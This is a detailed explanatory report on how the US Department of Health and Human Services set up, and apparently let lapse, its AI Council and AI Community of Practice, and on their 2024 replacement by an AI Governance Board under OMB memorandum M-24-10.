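# The HHS AI Council and AI Community of Practice

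## What the 2021 HHS AI Strategy asked of the two bodies

In January 2021, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) planned two internal bodies, the AI Council and the AI Community of Practice, to steer and spread its use of artificial intelligence. The department's first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021), describes the Council as a committee of people from the department's divisions and the Community as a voluntary network of staff who build AI or use it in their work. Neither seems to have lasted in that form. HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), written for the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), describes an AI Governance Board that first met in May 2024 and a "new" Community of Practice still taking shape, but does not mention the AI Council. HHS paired the board with a community again in its December 2025 strategy,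 according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

### A department of many agencies

HHS is a group of agencies under one Secretary. Its operating divisions (OpDivs) run programmes. Among them, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, devices and food, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and conducts medical research, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles public health, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) provides health coverage to more than 100 million people. The staff divisions (StaffDivs) support the Secretary's office in areas such as legal advice, budgets and public affairs.

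In 2015 HHS listed 11 operating divisions, each with its own mission statement. Its June 2026 list has 13 agencies outside the Secretary's offices, and HHS notes there that some divisions work "with a high level of independence". Counting staff divisions, HHS had 28 divisions in 2025, when it announced a plan to merge them into 15, according to GovWin IQ's *HHS Reorganization Takes Shape*.

In its plan for carrying out a new federal law on IT purchasing, HHS (2015) reported an annual budget of over $1 trillion, with about $5 billion spent on IT. Some divisions had larger IT portfolios than many Cabinet departments. HHS described a "federated model" in which each division governs its own IT, within departmental policy, through processes tied to its own mission and the money Congress votes for it.

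Under the thresholds HHS published in October 2016, a division with delegated authority decided on IT investments below $20 million a year or $100 million over five years, and department-level steering committees decided on larger ones. The department's Chief Information Officer (CIO) reviewed these delegations every year and could attach conditions. Even so, the "vast majority" of decisions on buying IT for programmes stayed in the operating divisions. Most AI pilots presumably fell far below the $20 million threshold.

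According to Federal News Network's *HHS CIO regains authority in latest reorganization* (2026), HHS leaders defended this arrangement in 2014, telling OMB and lawmakers that giving the departmental CIO authority over all IT projects would not work.

AI had already entered the department by the same route. GovWin IQ's *HHS Releases AI Strategy* (2021) lists some uses at the time: NIH was applying AI to lung scans to study COVID-19, CDC had launched a chatbot for initial coronavirus screening, and CMS had a bot that showed senior leaders which staff were accounted for. A division can run projects like these without asking headquarters, but another division may be building the same thing or have already learned that it doesn't work, and nobody is responsible for finding out.

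An AI council with a community of practice attached was a familiar arrangement for HHS, which usually addresses such problems by setting up a council. NIH's list of the cross-department groups it takes part in includes a council of chief information officers that meets monthly, a similar one for information security officers, another for grants managers, and communities of practice on recruitment and early-career staff. HHS also has a Data Council, which advises the Secretary on data policy and has two named officials as co-chairs.

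### The two executive orders

HHS wrote that its strategy was "aligned" with two executive orders by President Donald Trump. They asked for rather different things.

The White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) launched the American AI Initiative to keep the United States ahead in AI. Its six objectives were sustained investment in research, better access to federal data and computing, fewer barriers to the use of AI, sound technical standards, a trained workforce, and a plan to protect the American advantage from rivals. Agencies that fund or perform research had to treat AI as a research priority and budget for it. All agencies had to review their data and models for ways to open them to outside researchers. Regulators had to send OMB plans to make their work consistent with a forthcoming memorandum on AI regulation. The order also directed the HHS Secretary and other officials to give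 AI priority when allocating high-performance computing. It contained little on how agencies should govern their own use of AI.

That came with the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which Trump signed on 3 December 2020. It set nine principles for federal AI: agencies' use of it had to be lawful, purposeful, accurate, safe, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. It also gave agencies a sequence of dated duties:

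1. Within 30 days, name one or more responsible officials to coordinate the work.
2. Within 180 days of receiving guidance from the federal CIO Council (which had 60 days to write it), and every year afterwards, compile an inventory of current and planned AI uses, leaving out classified and sensitive ones.
3. Share the inventory with other agencies within 60 days of finishing it, and publish it within 120 days, as far as law and practicality allow.
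4. Within the same 120 days, write plans to bring AI applications into line with the order or to retire those that conflict with it. The responsible officials had to approve these plans.
5. Try to carry out the plans within 180 days of approval.

If every step had taken the full time allowed, the first inventory would have been due at the end of July 2021 and the plans to fix or retire systems at the end of November. The order did not cover AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors, or AI research and development, which is a large exemption for a department that includes NIH.

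The second order came late in the drafting of the strategy. Oki Mek, the department's first Chief AI Officer, told Nextgov that planning began in 2019 (*HHS Makes Strategic Moves to Achieve Ultimate ‘Artificial Intelligence Ambition’*, 2021). Workshops and leadership meetings followed through 2020. The Secretary's immediate office and the CIO's office then drafted the text and asked department leaders for comment. Mek posted the strategy on LinkedIn on 24 January 2021 (Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS releases AI strategy, establishes AI council*), four days after the administration that wrote it left office.

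### The Council's objectives and tasks

Section 3.1 of the strategy covers both bodies. In it, HHS gave the Council two objectives, which it called complementary. The Council was to "communicate and champion" the department's vision for AI, and to "execute and govern" the implementation of the strategy and of the priorities that would spread AI across the department. The first objective is advocacy and the second is management, and a body that does both is in an awkward position when a project it has championed goes badly.

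The first of four tasks, and the most substantial, was to set and execute priorities. The Council was to turn the strategy's broad aims into department-wide priorities, tell the divisions about them, and oversee the work using performance plans, implementation timelines, and key performance indicators (measures, chosen in advance, that show whether work is on course). It was to report on progress each year to the Secretary and the HHS Management Council.

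HHS's 2015 plan had described the Management Council as the department's highest body for management decisions, chaired by the Deputy Secretary and made up of the heads or chief operating officers of the operating divisions. A report to the Management Council would have put each division's progress on AI in front of the division leaders and their superior, the Deputy Secretary.

The strategy contains no indicators, baselines or targets, and no date for the first report. HHS also did not promise to publish the report. The Council was to use the performance plans "to drive accountability", which could mean that divisions would answer to the Council for their AI work, or only that the Council would keep track of its own. On either reading, the Council would choose the measures and report its own results against them.

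The second task was to cultivate partnerships. The Council was to bring together people interested in AI from within the department and from companies, universities, and state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and to match them to its priorities.

The third was to "provide governance support". This meant aligning the department's approach with White House guidance and working with HHS's existing governance forums and federal oversight offices. HHS did not say which forums, though the Data Council and the IT steering committees are obvious candidates. It also did not say whether the AI Council or a steering committee would prevail if they disagreed about a system.

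The last task was to sponsor the Community of Practice.

### The Community's membership and work

HHS opened the Community to "AI practitioners" at all employee levels in every division. Its examples included data scientists, machine learning experts, mathematicians, system developers, programmers and solution architects, as well as health scientists and programme leaders who use AI in their projects. A researcher who only ran models built by others could therefore join.

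Community members were to share lessons from their projects, identify opportunities to use AI, advise colleagues on expanding pilots, and help each other access tools, innovation labs and good practices. The Council would identify priorities, and the Community would connect them with practitioners' existing work.

The Council would set up work groups, each to advance a priority project, and members "may elect" to join them. These groups were the only place where the Council could have had people working directly on its priorities, and they depended on volunteers whom the divisions paid and supervised.

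The strategy said that the Council, "recognizing the importance of dedicated resources", would identify and provide what the Community needed. But it gave no amount, staff numbers or source of funds, and the Council had no stated budget of its own.

Ideas were also meant to pass mostly from the Council to the Community of Practice. Community members could give peer recommendations, but the strategy has no procedure for bringing a problem to the Council or getting an answer. HHS later said the newer community's goals included identifying issues for the AI Governance Board to consider.

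HHS's website has a second version of the department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021) with the same January date. It leaves mathematicians, health scientists and innovation labs out of the passages on the Community. It also omits civil rights laws, "including conscience and religious liberty provisions", from the rules that AI practice should respect. Press coverage from January 2021 matches the fuller version, so the shorter one is probably an earlier draft. The Council's objectives and tasks are the same in both.

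### The four focus areas

Section 3.2 sets out where the Council was to direct department-level support:

- **Workforce and culture:** training, and regular news to staff about how the department uses AI.
- **Health AI innovation and research:** new partnerships, and shared priorities to guide research grants.
- **Tools and resources:** wider access to data, software and good practice, partly through the Community, so that divisions would duplicate less work.
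- **Ethical, trustworthy use:** help for divisions in applying Executive Order 13960, including department-specific principles and existing cybersecurity frameworks.

HHS mentioned the AI use case inventory in the same section, as one example of an activity that the Council would "identify and support". The annual inventory was a presidential requirement with a deadline, so this is a surprisingly light touch. (A different list of four also circulates. GovCIO Media & Research's *HHS AI Chief Calls for Collaboration in Strategy Execution* gives the strategy's focuses as the Council, the Community, governance and compliance, and support for research.)

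### How much power the design gave the Council

Section 3.2 lists the Council's duties and then the responsibilities that the divisions would keep. The divisions would continue running AI pilots, writing policies and regulations for their own domains, "evaluating AI use cases and mitigating risk", and developing their own workforces. The strategy's success would depend mostly on these activities. Although the Council had to execute the plan, the divisions controlled the projects, the money and the decisions about what was safe enough to use.

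The strategy did not give the Council power to approve an AI system before use or to stop one afterwards. The closest wording is in the shorter version, where the department would promote "approved" AI technologies, vendors and processes through the Community. The fuller version uses "effective" instead of "approved". Neither version describes an approval procedure or assigns anyone to run one.

Executive Order 13960 left the power to end the use of a system with the agency's responsible officials, who had to approve plans for fixing or retiring AI. Perryn Ashmore, the department's CIO at the time, gave the related work to Mek. Ashmore told GovCIO Media & Research, in *HHS Establishes ‘AI Ambition’ in New Strategy*, that Mek would lead the annual inventory and the review of existing systems for consistency with the order. The strategy does not explain whether or how the Council would take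 part in that review.

HHS also named no chair for the Council in the strategy, set no meeting schedule and did not specify who the members would be. Mek told Nextgov that the drafters had prepared a governance structure alongside the strategy, and that the Council would have a chair and a co-chair. HHS had been more specific about its IT committees in its 2016 framework, which set out each one's purpose, its membership and the size of investment it could decide on.

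There is a fair case for the lighter design. The seven-page strategy was not a charter, and committees often settle their rules after they first meet. FDA reviewers know more about software in medical devices than a cross-department committee would, and a central veto in January 2021 might have delayed tools that divisions wanted for the pandemic. HHS had also told OMB a few years earlier that central control of IT would not work, so it was unlikely to try it first with AI.

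The AI Council could not command the divisions, so it had to persuade them, and the annual report was its best means of doing so. Division heads or their chief operating officers sat on the Management Council, and none of them would have wanted the Deputy Secretary to see their division lagging behind the others. To use the report this way, the AI Council needed indicators that could show when a division was falling short, and members willing to report this about their own divisions.

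## Membership, meetings and decisions from 2021 to 2023

### The first Chief AI Officer

Oki Mek, a career official in the department's IT organisation, was given the job of setting up the two bodies. In Nextgov's *HHS Names First Ever Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2021), CIO Perryn Ashmore said he had named Mek Chief AI Officer "for the Office of the Chief Information Officer". Mek was to coordinate that office's work on Executive Order 13960 and follow the strategy, which Nextgov credited to Charles Keckler, the Associate Deputy Secretary.

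Sources disagree about when Oki Mek became HHS's Chief AI Officer. GovExec's short biography, *Oki Mek*, gives 14 December 2020, eleven days after Trump signed the order. Jordan Smith and Lamar Johnson of MeriTalk also give December 2020, while GovCIO Media & Research gives January 2021. Federal News Network's exit interview with Mek, *First HHS chief AI officer sees promise in 100 AI use cases* (Heckman, 2022), gives March 2021. March must be wrong, since the press was already calling Mek Chief AI Officer in January. Most likely he started on 14 December and the news came out a month later.

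According to Johnson, Mek had joined HHS in October 2010 as an information system security officer, after nearly eight years as a contractor at the Department of Energy. He later became chief technology officer of HHS's acquisition division, where he worked on a blockchain system for purchasing data, and then a senior adviser to the CIO.

### Who was to lead the Council and sit on it

In January 2021 Mek confirmed to Nextgov that he would co-chair the Council. The chair would be a senior official who reported directly to the Secretary. Mek had limited influence over the divisions because he worked for the CIO and they made most of their own IT decisions. The chair could have taken disputes to the Secretary, whom the divisions had to obey.

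It is unclear whether anyone ever held the post. The administration that planned it left office that month, so the choice was probably left to officials who had not written the strategy. A year later, Mek's slides still showed a chair and a co-chair without names.

The members were to be leaders from the operating and staff divisions. Mek wanted both technical and non-technical people who were "deeply familiar with the mission and operations" of their own division and had experience of AI, or at least an interest in it. At an Nvidia event later in 2021, he said that every operating and staff division should have a voice in how the department carried out the strategy, according to GovCIO Media & Research. With one member from each division, the Council would have had more than two dozen people.

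Mek did not tell Nextgov how senior the members should be or who would choose them. Seniority matters because a division's deputy head can commit staff and money during a meeting, while a data scientist would need approval first. HHS does not appear to have published a charter or member list for the Council, so it is unknown who the divisions sent or whether all of them sent someone.

### When the two bodies started

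For most of 2021 the Council was only a plan. GovExec's undated biography describes Mek as "working on forming" it. GovCIO Media's *HHS Developing Playbook to Overcome Artificial Intelligence Adoption Challenges* reports that he was still forming both the Council and the Community on 29 July 2021, when he spoke about his "top-down and bottom-up approach" at a Nextgov event.

Around the end of 2021, HHS still had much of this work to do. GovCIO Media's *HHS Releases Trustworthy AI Playbook, Website*, published nearly a year after the strategy, lists "standing up the HHS AI Council" among the department's plans for 2022. In mid-January 2022, Mek still called the Council's governance model a draft.

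Federal News Network reported that Mek launched both bodies before he left at the end of February 2022. If so, the Council started in the seven months after the July event, probably near the end of that period. HHS does not appear to have published the date of a first meeting, or an agenda or minutes for any meeting, so how often the Council met is also unknown.

The Community may have started a little earlier. One of Mek's January 2022 slides is headed "HHS AI Community of Practice | AI Office Updates", which suggests that his office had already used the slide to brief Community members. GovCIO Media also listed "cultivating" the Community among HHS's plans for 2022, and that word suggests the Community already existed.

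### The draft governance model of January 2022

Mek gave the most detailed known description of the Council on 14 January 2022, at a public showcase on AI in health IT. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), an HHS staff division, hosted the showcase and published the slides (ONC, 2022).

Mek's draft had three levels. At the top, the chair and co-chair would lead implementation of the strategy, manage communications outside the department, and help align AI initiatives inside it. Below them, the Council's members, the "division representatives", would provide "oversight and guidance" on AI adoption. At the third level, the Community's "division volunteers" would build a culture around AI, offer insights and recommendations, and support shared resources.

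The Council was to give "guidance or recommendations" on how HHS and its outside partners developed and used AI. Mek grouped its functions under four headings that closely follow the four tasks in the strategy. Under governance, the Council would recommend policy, coordinate with existing governance bodies, and help divisions comply with the principles for trustworthy AI. Under partnerships, it would contribute to interagency work and set up forums for people inside and outside the department.

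The details under those headings are weaker than the strategy's in several places:

| | Strategy, January 2021 | Mek's slides, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing the strategy | "Execute and govern" | "Govern" |
| Priorities | Set and execute them, and oversee the work with performance plans, timelines and indicators | Vote on them, give "executive guidance", and advise on the initiatives that support them |
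| Reporting | Yearly, to the Secretary and the Management Council | "Share AI progress with HHS leadership" |
| AI use case inventory | "Identify and support" it | "Maintain awareness" of it |
| Work groups | Set them up | "Prompt" their creation |
| The Community | Sponsor it and provide what it needs | Sponsor it, encourage leaders to support it, and obtain its input "on a routine basis" |

The loss of the yearly report is probably the most serious of these changes, because an occasional email would be enough to "share AI progress". The performance plans and indicators are also gone. Less changed on the inventory, because the strategy had required little. The Community gained slightly, because the strategy had not required the Council to ask its members for anything.

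Mek seems to have left out "execute" deliberately, since the rest of the strategy's sentence on the Council's objectives was kept almost word for word. Still, it is possible to read too much into two slides that were prepared for an outside audience and had to be short, and the strategy had never let the Council approve or stop an AI system either.

Mek had reason to be modest about what the Council could do. In October 2021 he told an online audience that HHS had a much smaller AI budget than the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's AI office, and that the center had more "hard authority" to carry out a strategy (Brust 2021, *HHS AI strategy hinges on culture shift, knowledge exchange*, Federal News Network). That same week, *HHS AI chief sees promise in emulating the DOD* (Nyczepir 2021) described Mek's challenge as getting more funding, personnel and "convening authority",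 the power to call people together from across the department. Mek had asked for all three, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s first chief AI officer departs after 1 year*, but there is no sign that he received them before he left.

The slides also list four "general voting topics" for the Council:

- issuing formal recommendations
- setting department-wide AI priorities
- approving AI work products that apply across HHS
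- improving how the Council itself operates

The Council could use these votes to decide what to advise and what to call a priority, but not to approve or shut down a particular system or to spend money. Mek's slides do not give a quorum or the majority needed to pass a proposal, or show whether the FDA's vote would count as much as a small staff division's.

### A hypothetical proposal

HHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, a selection of projects from fiscal year 2022, includes two similar chatbots. CMS was developing one to answer questions about building security and badges, and the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which awards health grants, had one for users of its grants system. In a hypothetical example of how the model would have worked, a developer on the HRSA project belongs to the Community and proposes a common test for wrong answers, which every division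 would run before launching a chatbot.

The developer would first raise the idea with other members, who could adopt it as one of the Community's recommendations. The Council was supposed to obtain such input routinely, but Mek's slides do not assign anyone to take a recommendation to the Council or put it on the agenda, and they set no deadline for an answer. Mek's office would probably have had to do this work, and it was already asking for more staff. The proposal could easily stall at this stage without anyone having rejected it.

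If the idea did reach the agenda, the Council could prompt a work group to write the test. The group would depend on volunteers with other jobs, and a CMS manager with a launch date might not spare anyone. The group's draft would go back to the Council for a vote, either as a formal recommendation or as a work product for the whole department. The Council would need one meeting to take up the idea and another to vote on the draft, so even a group that worked quickly might have to wait for the next meeting.

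Even if the Council voted to recommend the test, CMS could still launch its chatbot without running it. Only someone with authority over the divisions could order them to use the test. A chair who reported to the Secretary would have been most useful here, because the chair could have asked the Secretary to give that order.

### The playbook, the website and the talks

There is no public record of any vote by the Council. Most of the documented work from this period came from Mek's office, the Office of the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer (OCAIO).

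Its main product was a guide to using AI responsibly. The public version, HHS's *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook* (September 2021), is an executive summary. The full version, with sample use cases and checklists for reviewing risks, was on the department's intranet. The OCAIO wrote the guide to help divisions follow Executive Order 13960 and condensed the order's nine principles into six. AI at HHS should be fair and impartial, transparent and explainable, responsible and accountable, safe and secure, robust and reliable, and protective of privacy.

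The OCAIO's guidance was mainly for division leaders and project managers. It divided an AI project into four phases, from the first idea to operation and maintenance, and listed questions to ask in each. At the start, for example, a team should ask whether the quantity it wants a model to predict is correlated with a protected characteristic such as race. The OCAIO illustrated the risk with a model that uses health spending as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients tend to spend less than white patients with the same needs, so the model could worsen Black patients' access to care.

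The OCAIO stated in the playbook's introduction that the document was not a formal policy or standard, but hoped it would become a framework for later HHS policies. It encouraged divisions to check their existing systems against the principles and to read the playbook before starting new ones.

The Council's four voting topics included approving documents like the playbook. But HHS was still planning to set up the Council when it released the playbook to the public, so the Council probably never voted on it.

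At the July 2021 event, Mek said his office was developing performance indicators, which the strategy had called for but not supplied. It was also developing a capability maturity model, a scale for rating how well an organisation does something. "You can't manage something you can't measure," he told the audience. HHS does not appear to have published the model or any ratings based on it.

The department launched its AI website around the end of 2021 and put the playbook's summary on it. Mek's slides show that the site also covered the strategy, the relevant laws, the department's accomplishments, and current activities, including the Council and the Community.

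HHS also ran a series of lunch-and-learn talks for staff. Mek told Federal News Network that the guests included winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The talks suited the Community's purpose, but it is unclear whether the Community or Mek's office organised them.

The evidence on the Community's other work comes almost entirely from Mek. He said in the exit interview that it had helped members share best practices and had made projects better known. In October 2021, when HHS had 107 AI use cases under way, he suggested that a team with little money might find a better-funded team working on a similar problem and ask to join its project. That would have saved the department money, but there is no published example of two teams doing it. There is also no published figure for how many people joined the Community.

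Mek's account of the Council is just as general. He said it had ensured every division "had a voice in how we carried out the strategy". This is the best evidence that the Council did any work, but it comes from the man who set it up, and the published interview does not mention any decision the Council made.

### After Mek

Mek, the Council's co-chair, left on 26 February 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Karl Mathias was due to start on 14 March as the department's eighth CIO in seven years, taking over the office that housed the AI programme.

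FedScoop's article on the departure lists several jobs for Mek's successor, including the AI use case inventory. The department already had a rough count, but Mek said in the exit interview that officials had been unable to tell whether the projects counted followed federal policy, and that "there was little oversight". HHS also expected the Council to issue guidance on ethical algorithms in 2022, but none seems to have appeared under the Council's name.

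Johnson reported that Greg Singleton became the second Chief AI Officer on 28 February. He had joined HHS in October 2017, directed its health-sector cybersecurity centre, and managed many of the department's COVID-19 data systems. He was still in the post in May 2024. Alder reported in *HHS names acting chief AI officer as it searches for permanent official* that HHS then named an acting replacement, and that a spokesperson said OMB now required a Chief AI Officer at the executive level.

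Singleton may have succeeded Mek as co-chair, but no public source confirms it. *Greg Singleton*, a biography from the health insurers' trade association AHIP, describes him as coordinating implementation of the department's AI strategy. The strategy had made the Council the lead for that work, but the biography does not mention it.

In its introduction to the 2022 use cases, HHS credited the OCAIO alone with creating the inventory. The department's fiscal year 2025 budget request sought $6 million for the office and said it had coordinated 156 AI use cases, set up a large language model for staff to test on internal tasks, and written guidance on using AI from outside companies, according to GovWin's *AI in the Federal Health Sector* (2024). GovWin's summary does not mention the Council, although such guidance would have been a natural subject for it.

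HHS does not appear to have published a yearly report from the Council for 2021, 2022 or 2023. Such reports would show whether the Council was meeting in these years. HHS had never promised to publish them, so they may have gone to the Secretary in private.

By the end of 2023 the Secretary, Xavier Becerra, had asked Micky Tripathi, the head of ONC, to help coordinate the department's work on AI. Tripathi's testimony to a House committee on 13 December, *Statement of Micky Tripathi* (Tripathi, 2023), listed AI activities at nine HHS agencies and offices, including the FDA's authorisation of more than 690 AI-enabled devices and the CDC's plans for its own AI strategy. His list of the department's actions to date included neither the Council nor the Community. He was mostly describing regulation and research, so he might have left out an internal committee even if it was still active.

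## The Governance Board and the new Community of Practice in 2024

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, six weeks before Tripathi's testimony. The order covered AI across the whole economy, but two of its provisions changed how HHS organised its own work. One required the department to set up an AI Task Force. The other led OMB to write binding rules on how agencies should govern their AI, including who had to be in charge.

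### The AI Task Force

The White House gave the HHS Secretary 90 days to create the Task Force, in consultation with the Secretaries of Defense and Veterans Affairs. The Task Force then had a year to write a strategic plan for the responsible use of AI in health and human services. The plan had to cover medical research, drug and device safety, the delivery and financing of care, and public health, and could propose new regulation. Most of this work concerned AI in hospitals, insurance companies and laboratories, whereas HHS had planned the Council mainly to deal with its own use of AI.

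The Task Force started in January 2024, according to NIH's 2023 list of cross-department groups. It had a steering committee, a programme management office and seven working groups, including one on the department's internal operations. In March 2024 Greg Singleton, who was still Chief AI Officer, told a conference that the members were mostly the heads of HHS agencies. Healthcare Dive reported that they met monthly to answer questions from the working groups. Singleton also mentioned a group on ethics and responsibility, which appears in NIH's list for 2024.

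Less than five months after the order, HHS had agency heads meeting every month about AI, with working groups under them. The Council had taken about a year to get started, if it started at all. Unlike the Council, the Task Force had a deadline from the President and a specific document to produce.

HHS released the strategic plan on 10 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025).

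### What OMB required

OMB director Shalanda Young issued the office's rules on 28 March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), better known as M-24-10.

Every agency had 60 days, until 27 May, to name a Chief AI Officer. Agencies that already had one, like HHS, had to consider whether that person needed more authority or whether to appoint someone else. In large departments, the officer had to be in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, or at an equivalent level, and be senior enough to deal regularly with the Deputy Secretary.

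Young listed 21 duties for these officers. They were to advise the head of the agency, maintain the AI use case inventory, write a compliance plan and an AI strategy, and run a risk management programme. They also had to work with other officials to set up controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules.

The Chief AI Officer's most concrete powers concerned "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, meaning uses in which a system's output was a principal basis for a decision or action affecting people's safety or rights. Agencies had to apply a set of minimum safeguards to such systems by 1 December 2024 or stop using them. The officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system. The officer could also decide, after a documented risk assessment, that a system OMB presumed to be in one of the two categories did not belong there. The officer could not delegate that decision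 and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

Each large department also had to convene an AI Governance Board within the same 60 days. The Board was to govern the department's use of AI by removing barriers and managing risks. The Deputy Secretary had to chair it, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair, and neither could delegate the role. The full Board had to meet at least twice a year.

The members had to include senior officials responsible for more than a dozen functions, among them IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, procurement, budget and legal advice, as well as people putting AI to use in the agency's programmes. Young also encouraged boards to consult outside experts.

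An agency could use an existing committee as its board if the committee met these conditions or could be changed to meet them. On paper, the AI Council was a good candidate because the plan Mek described to Nextgov already gave it a senior chair and made the Chief AI Officer co-chair. HHS could have kept the Council by making the Deputy Secretary its chair and adding the specialists on OMB's list.

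### An acting Chief AI Officer and a new office

HHS replaced its Chief AI Officer shortly before the deadline. Alder found that the department's website still listed Singleton in the role on 14 May 2024, and that HHS had last reviewed the page naming Micky Tripathi on 24 May. Tripathi, already co-chair of the Task Force, became acting Chief AI Officer while continuing to lead ONC. Singleton stayed in the department's IT workforce.

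On 25 July HHS moved the AI programme into Tripathi's organisation. It put a new title, Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, in front of ONC's old name and shortened the result to ASTP/ONC. Oversight of technology, data and AI policy passed to ASTP/ONC from the Assistant Secretary for Administration, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS Announces Reorganization to Bolster Cybersecurity & AI Strategy and Policy* (2024). The Chief AI Officer thus left the CIO's office, where Mek had started the post. (HHS reversed the move on 31 March 2026, as Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Reverses 2024 Reorganization* reported.)

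ASTP/ONC was to have a new Office of the Chief Technology Officer, which would house the department's technology, data and AI chiefs. HHS was still looking to fill all three posts, according to FedScoop's *Staffing, AI policy top of mind for HHS’s new technology-focused assistant secretary*. Healthcare Dive's *HHS reorganizes technology functions, renames ONC* reported that the permanent AI chief would set AI policy for the department and coordinate its approach to AI in healthcare.

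The Chief Technology Officer would oversee the Chief AI Officer, which would put a permanent appointee two levels below Tripathi. This was somewhat at odds with OMB's requirement that the Chief AI Officer deal regularly with the Deputy Secretary. The extra level made little practical difference while Tripathi was both Assistant Secretary and acting Chief AI Officer.

Tripathi said that only three people at HHS had focused on AI before the reorganisation, and that two of them had joined shortly before it, according to GovCIO Media's *Micky Tripathi*. He must have meant staff at headquarters, since NIH and the FDA had their own AI specialists. He called the work "already an underfunded activity". Earlier staff may have left, but if the office was this small in 2022 and 2023, it would have struggled to run a council of more than two dozen members alongside the inventory.

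He also wanted more uniform rules. For example, he wanted any NIH policy on using generative AI in peer review to be consistent with policy across the department. Under the 2021 strategy, the divisions had kept responsibility for policies in their own domains.

### The Board's first meeting and the Senior Liaisons

HHS reported in its September 2024 compliance plan to OMB that its AI Governance Board had first met in May and would meet again in late autumn. Deputy Secretary Andrea Palm chaired the board, and the acting Chief AI Officer was "co-chair", a role OMB called "vice-chair". The members were senior leaders from the operating and staff divisions.

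HHS did not give the day of the first meeting. If the Board met early in May, Singleton may still have been Chief AI Officer. HHS also does not appear to have published the members' names, an agenda or any decisions. It is unclear whether the autumn meeting took place. HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions only the May meeting.

Between meetings, the OCAIO worked with the divisions through Senior Liaisons for AI. Each operating and staff division had to name one liaison as its single point of contact. The liaisons' first major task was to help compile and publish the 2024 inventory, which listed 271 use cases across 13 agencies.

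The Council was also meant to give headquarters a contact in every division, but its members were to meet and vote together. The compliance plan describes no meetings or votes for the liaisons. This arrangement suited the OCAIO, which had a few staff and a December deadline, because the office could ask a liaison for a list of systems without waiting for a committee to agree. However, the divisions had less say, at least below the Board.

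The OCAIO also sent the divisions several internal memoranda on OMB's requirements and began reviewing their AI policies. HHS expected the review to lead to "new or superseding policies" for the whole department where necessary. The OCAIO would help divisions identify their safety-impacting and rights-impacting systems and bring them into compliance, and it would decide on waivers. The divisions still ran the projects but could no longer decide on their own whether these systems were safe enough to use.

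### What happened to the Council

The compliance plan does not mention the AI Council or the 2021 strategy, although it cites both executive orders with which HHS had aligned the strategy.

This is fairly good evidence that the Council was inactive by September 2024. The plan describes the Task Force, the liaisons and the Community of Practice as well as the Board. HHS would have had reason to include an active council of division leaders too, if only to explain how its job differed from the Board's.

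The omission is much weaker evidence about when or how the Council ended. HHS wrote the seven-page plan to answer a new memorandum and had no need to account for older committees. It might have written the same plan whether the Council stopped meeting in 2022 or continued until the Board replaced it.

No public document appears to dissolve the Council, rename it or merge it into the Board, and HHS may never have written one. The Council came from a strategy rather than a law or regulation, so it could have ended simply because its meetings stopped.

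The 2025 strategic plan is slight evidence against a merger. In the governance section, HHS wrote that it had "created" the Board, and did not mention a predecessor. But HHS called its list of actions non-exhaustive, and departments sometimes present a reorganised committee as a new one.

NIH's list of cross-department groups for 2021 includes the HHS Data Council but not an AI Council, which is unsurprising because Mek was still forming it. The 2023 list includes the AI Task Force but still no AI Council, although NIH should have had a seat on one. This is weak evidence, because NIH could have missed the Council or listed it under another name.

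The Council's aims outlasted the Council itself. Palm's letter introducing the 2025 plan gives four aims that match, almost one for one, the Council's four focus areas as GovCIO Media & Research listed them in 2021. Both lists use the word "democratize". The word is common in technology strategies, so this may be a coincidence. But if the drafters were working from the 2021 strategy, they knew about the Council and chose not to mention it.

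The Council had probably gradually become inactive before the Board first met. Neither Tripathi's 2023 testimony nor the published record of the OCAIO's work mentions it, which fits this explanation better than a merger in 2024.

### The new Community of Practice

In September 2024 HHS was setting up a "new" Community of Practice, to be led by the OCAIO. "New" could mean that the 2021 community had lapsed or that HHS was replacing it. By January 2025 HHS counted the Community among the bodies it had created.

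The Community's web page is undated, but "ASTP/OCAIO" appears on it, so HHS must have written it after the reorganisation of July 2024. The Community was open to all HHS employees, including those with no AI project. The 2021 community had also been broad, but HHS had described its members as AI practitioners.

Employees could take part in three ways:

- **Mailing list:** news about AI in health and human services, and messages from the OCAIO.
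- **Microsoft Teams:** a space for collaboration and shared documents. People without Teams could get the documents from another site.
- **Work groups:** a choice of five "first" groups, each with its own mailing list and meeting schedule.

The strategic plan gives work groups on AI policymaking and on AI talent and workforce development as examples, but does not name the others. Procurement and AI tools are plausible guesses, because in September HHS had listed both among the subjects it wanted the Community to share knowledge about.

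The Community was also meant to bring priority issues to the OCAIO for coordination across divisions and to help identify issues for the Board. The 2021 strategy had included no such way to raise issues to a higher level.

The HRSA developer who wanted a common test for chatbots would have had an easier time under this arrangement. They could raise the idea in a work group, and the OCAIO, which ran the Community, could write the test into its guidance. If a division objected, the Chief AI Officer could take the matter to the Board, where the Deputy Secretary could settle it. But HHS published no deadline for answering suggestions, and the Board might not meet for six months. A chatbot that answered questions about building badges would probably fall outside the two categories for which OMB required safeguards, so the OCAIO would have had to decide the test was worth imposing anyway.

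### The Council and the Board compared

| | AI Council | AI Governance Board |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | HHS's own 2021 strategy | OMB memorandum M-24-10, under Executive Order 14110 |
| Chair | An unnamed senior official reporting to the Secretary | The Deputy Secretary |
| Chief AI Officer's role | Co-chair | Co-chair ("vice-chair" in OMB's rules) |
| Members | Division leaders or representatives, with no stated rank | Senior division leaders, including officials for functions that OMB listed |
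| Meetings | No stated schedule | At least twice a year |
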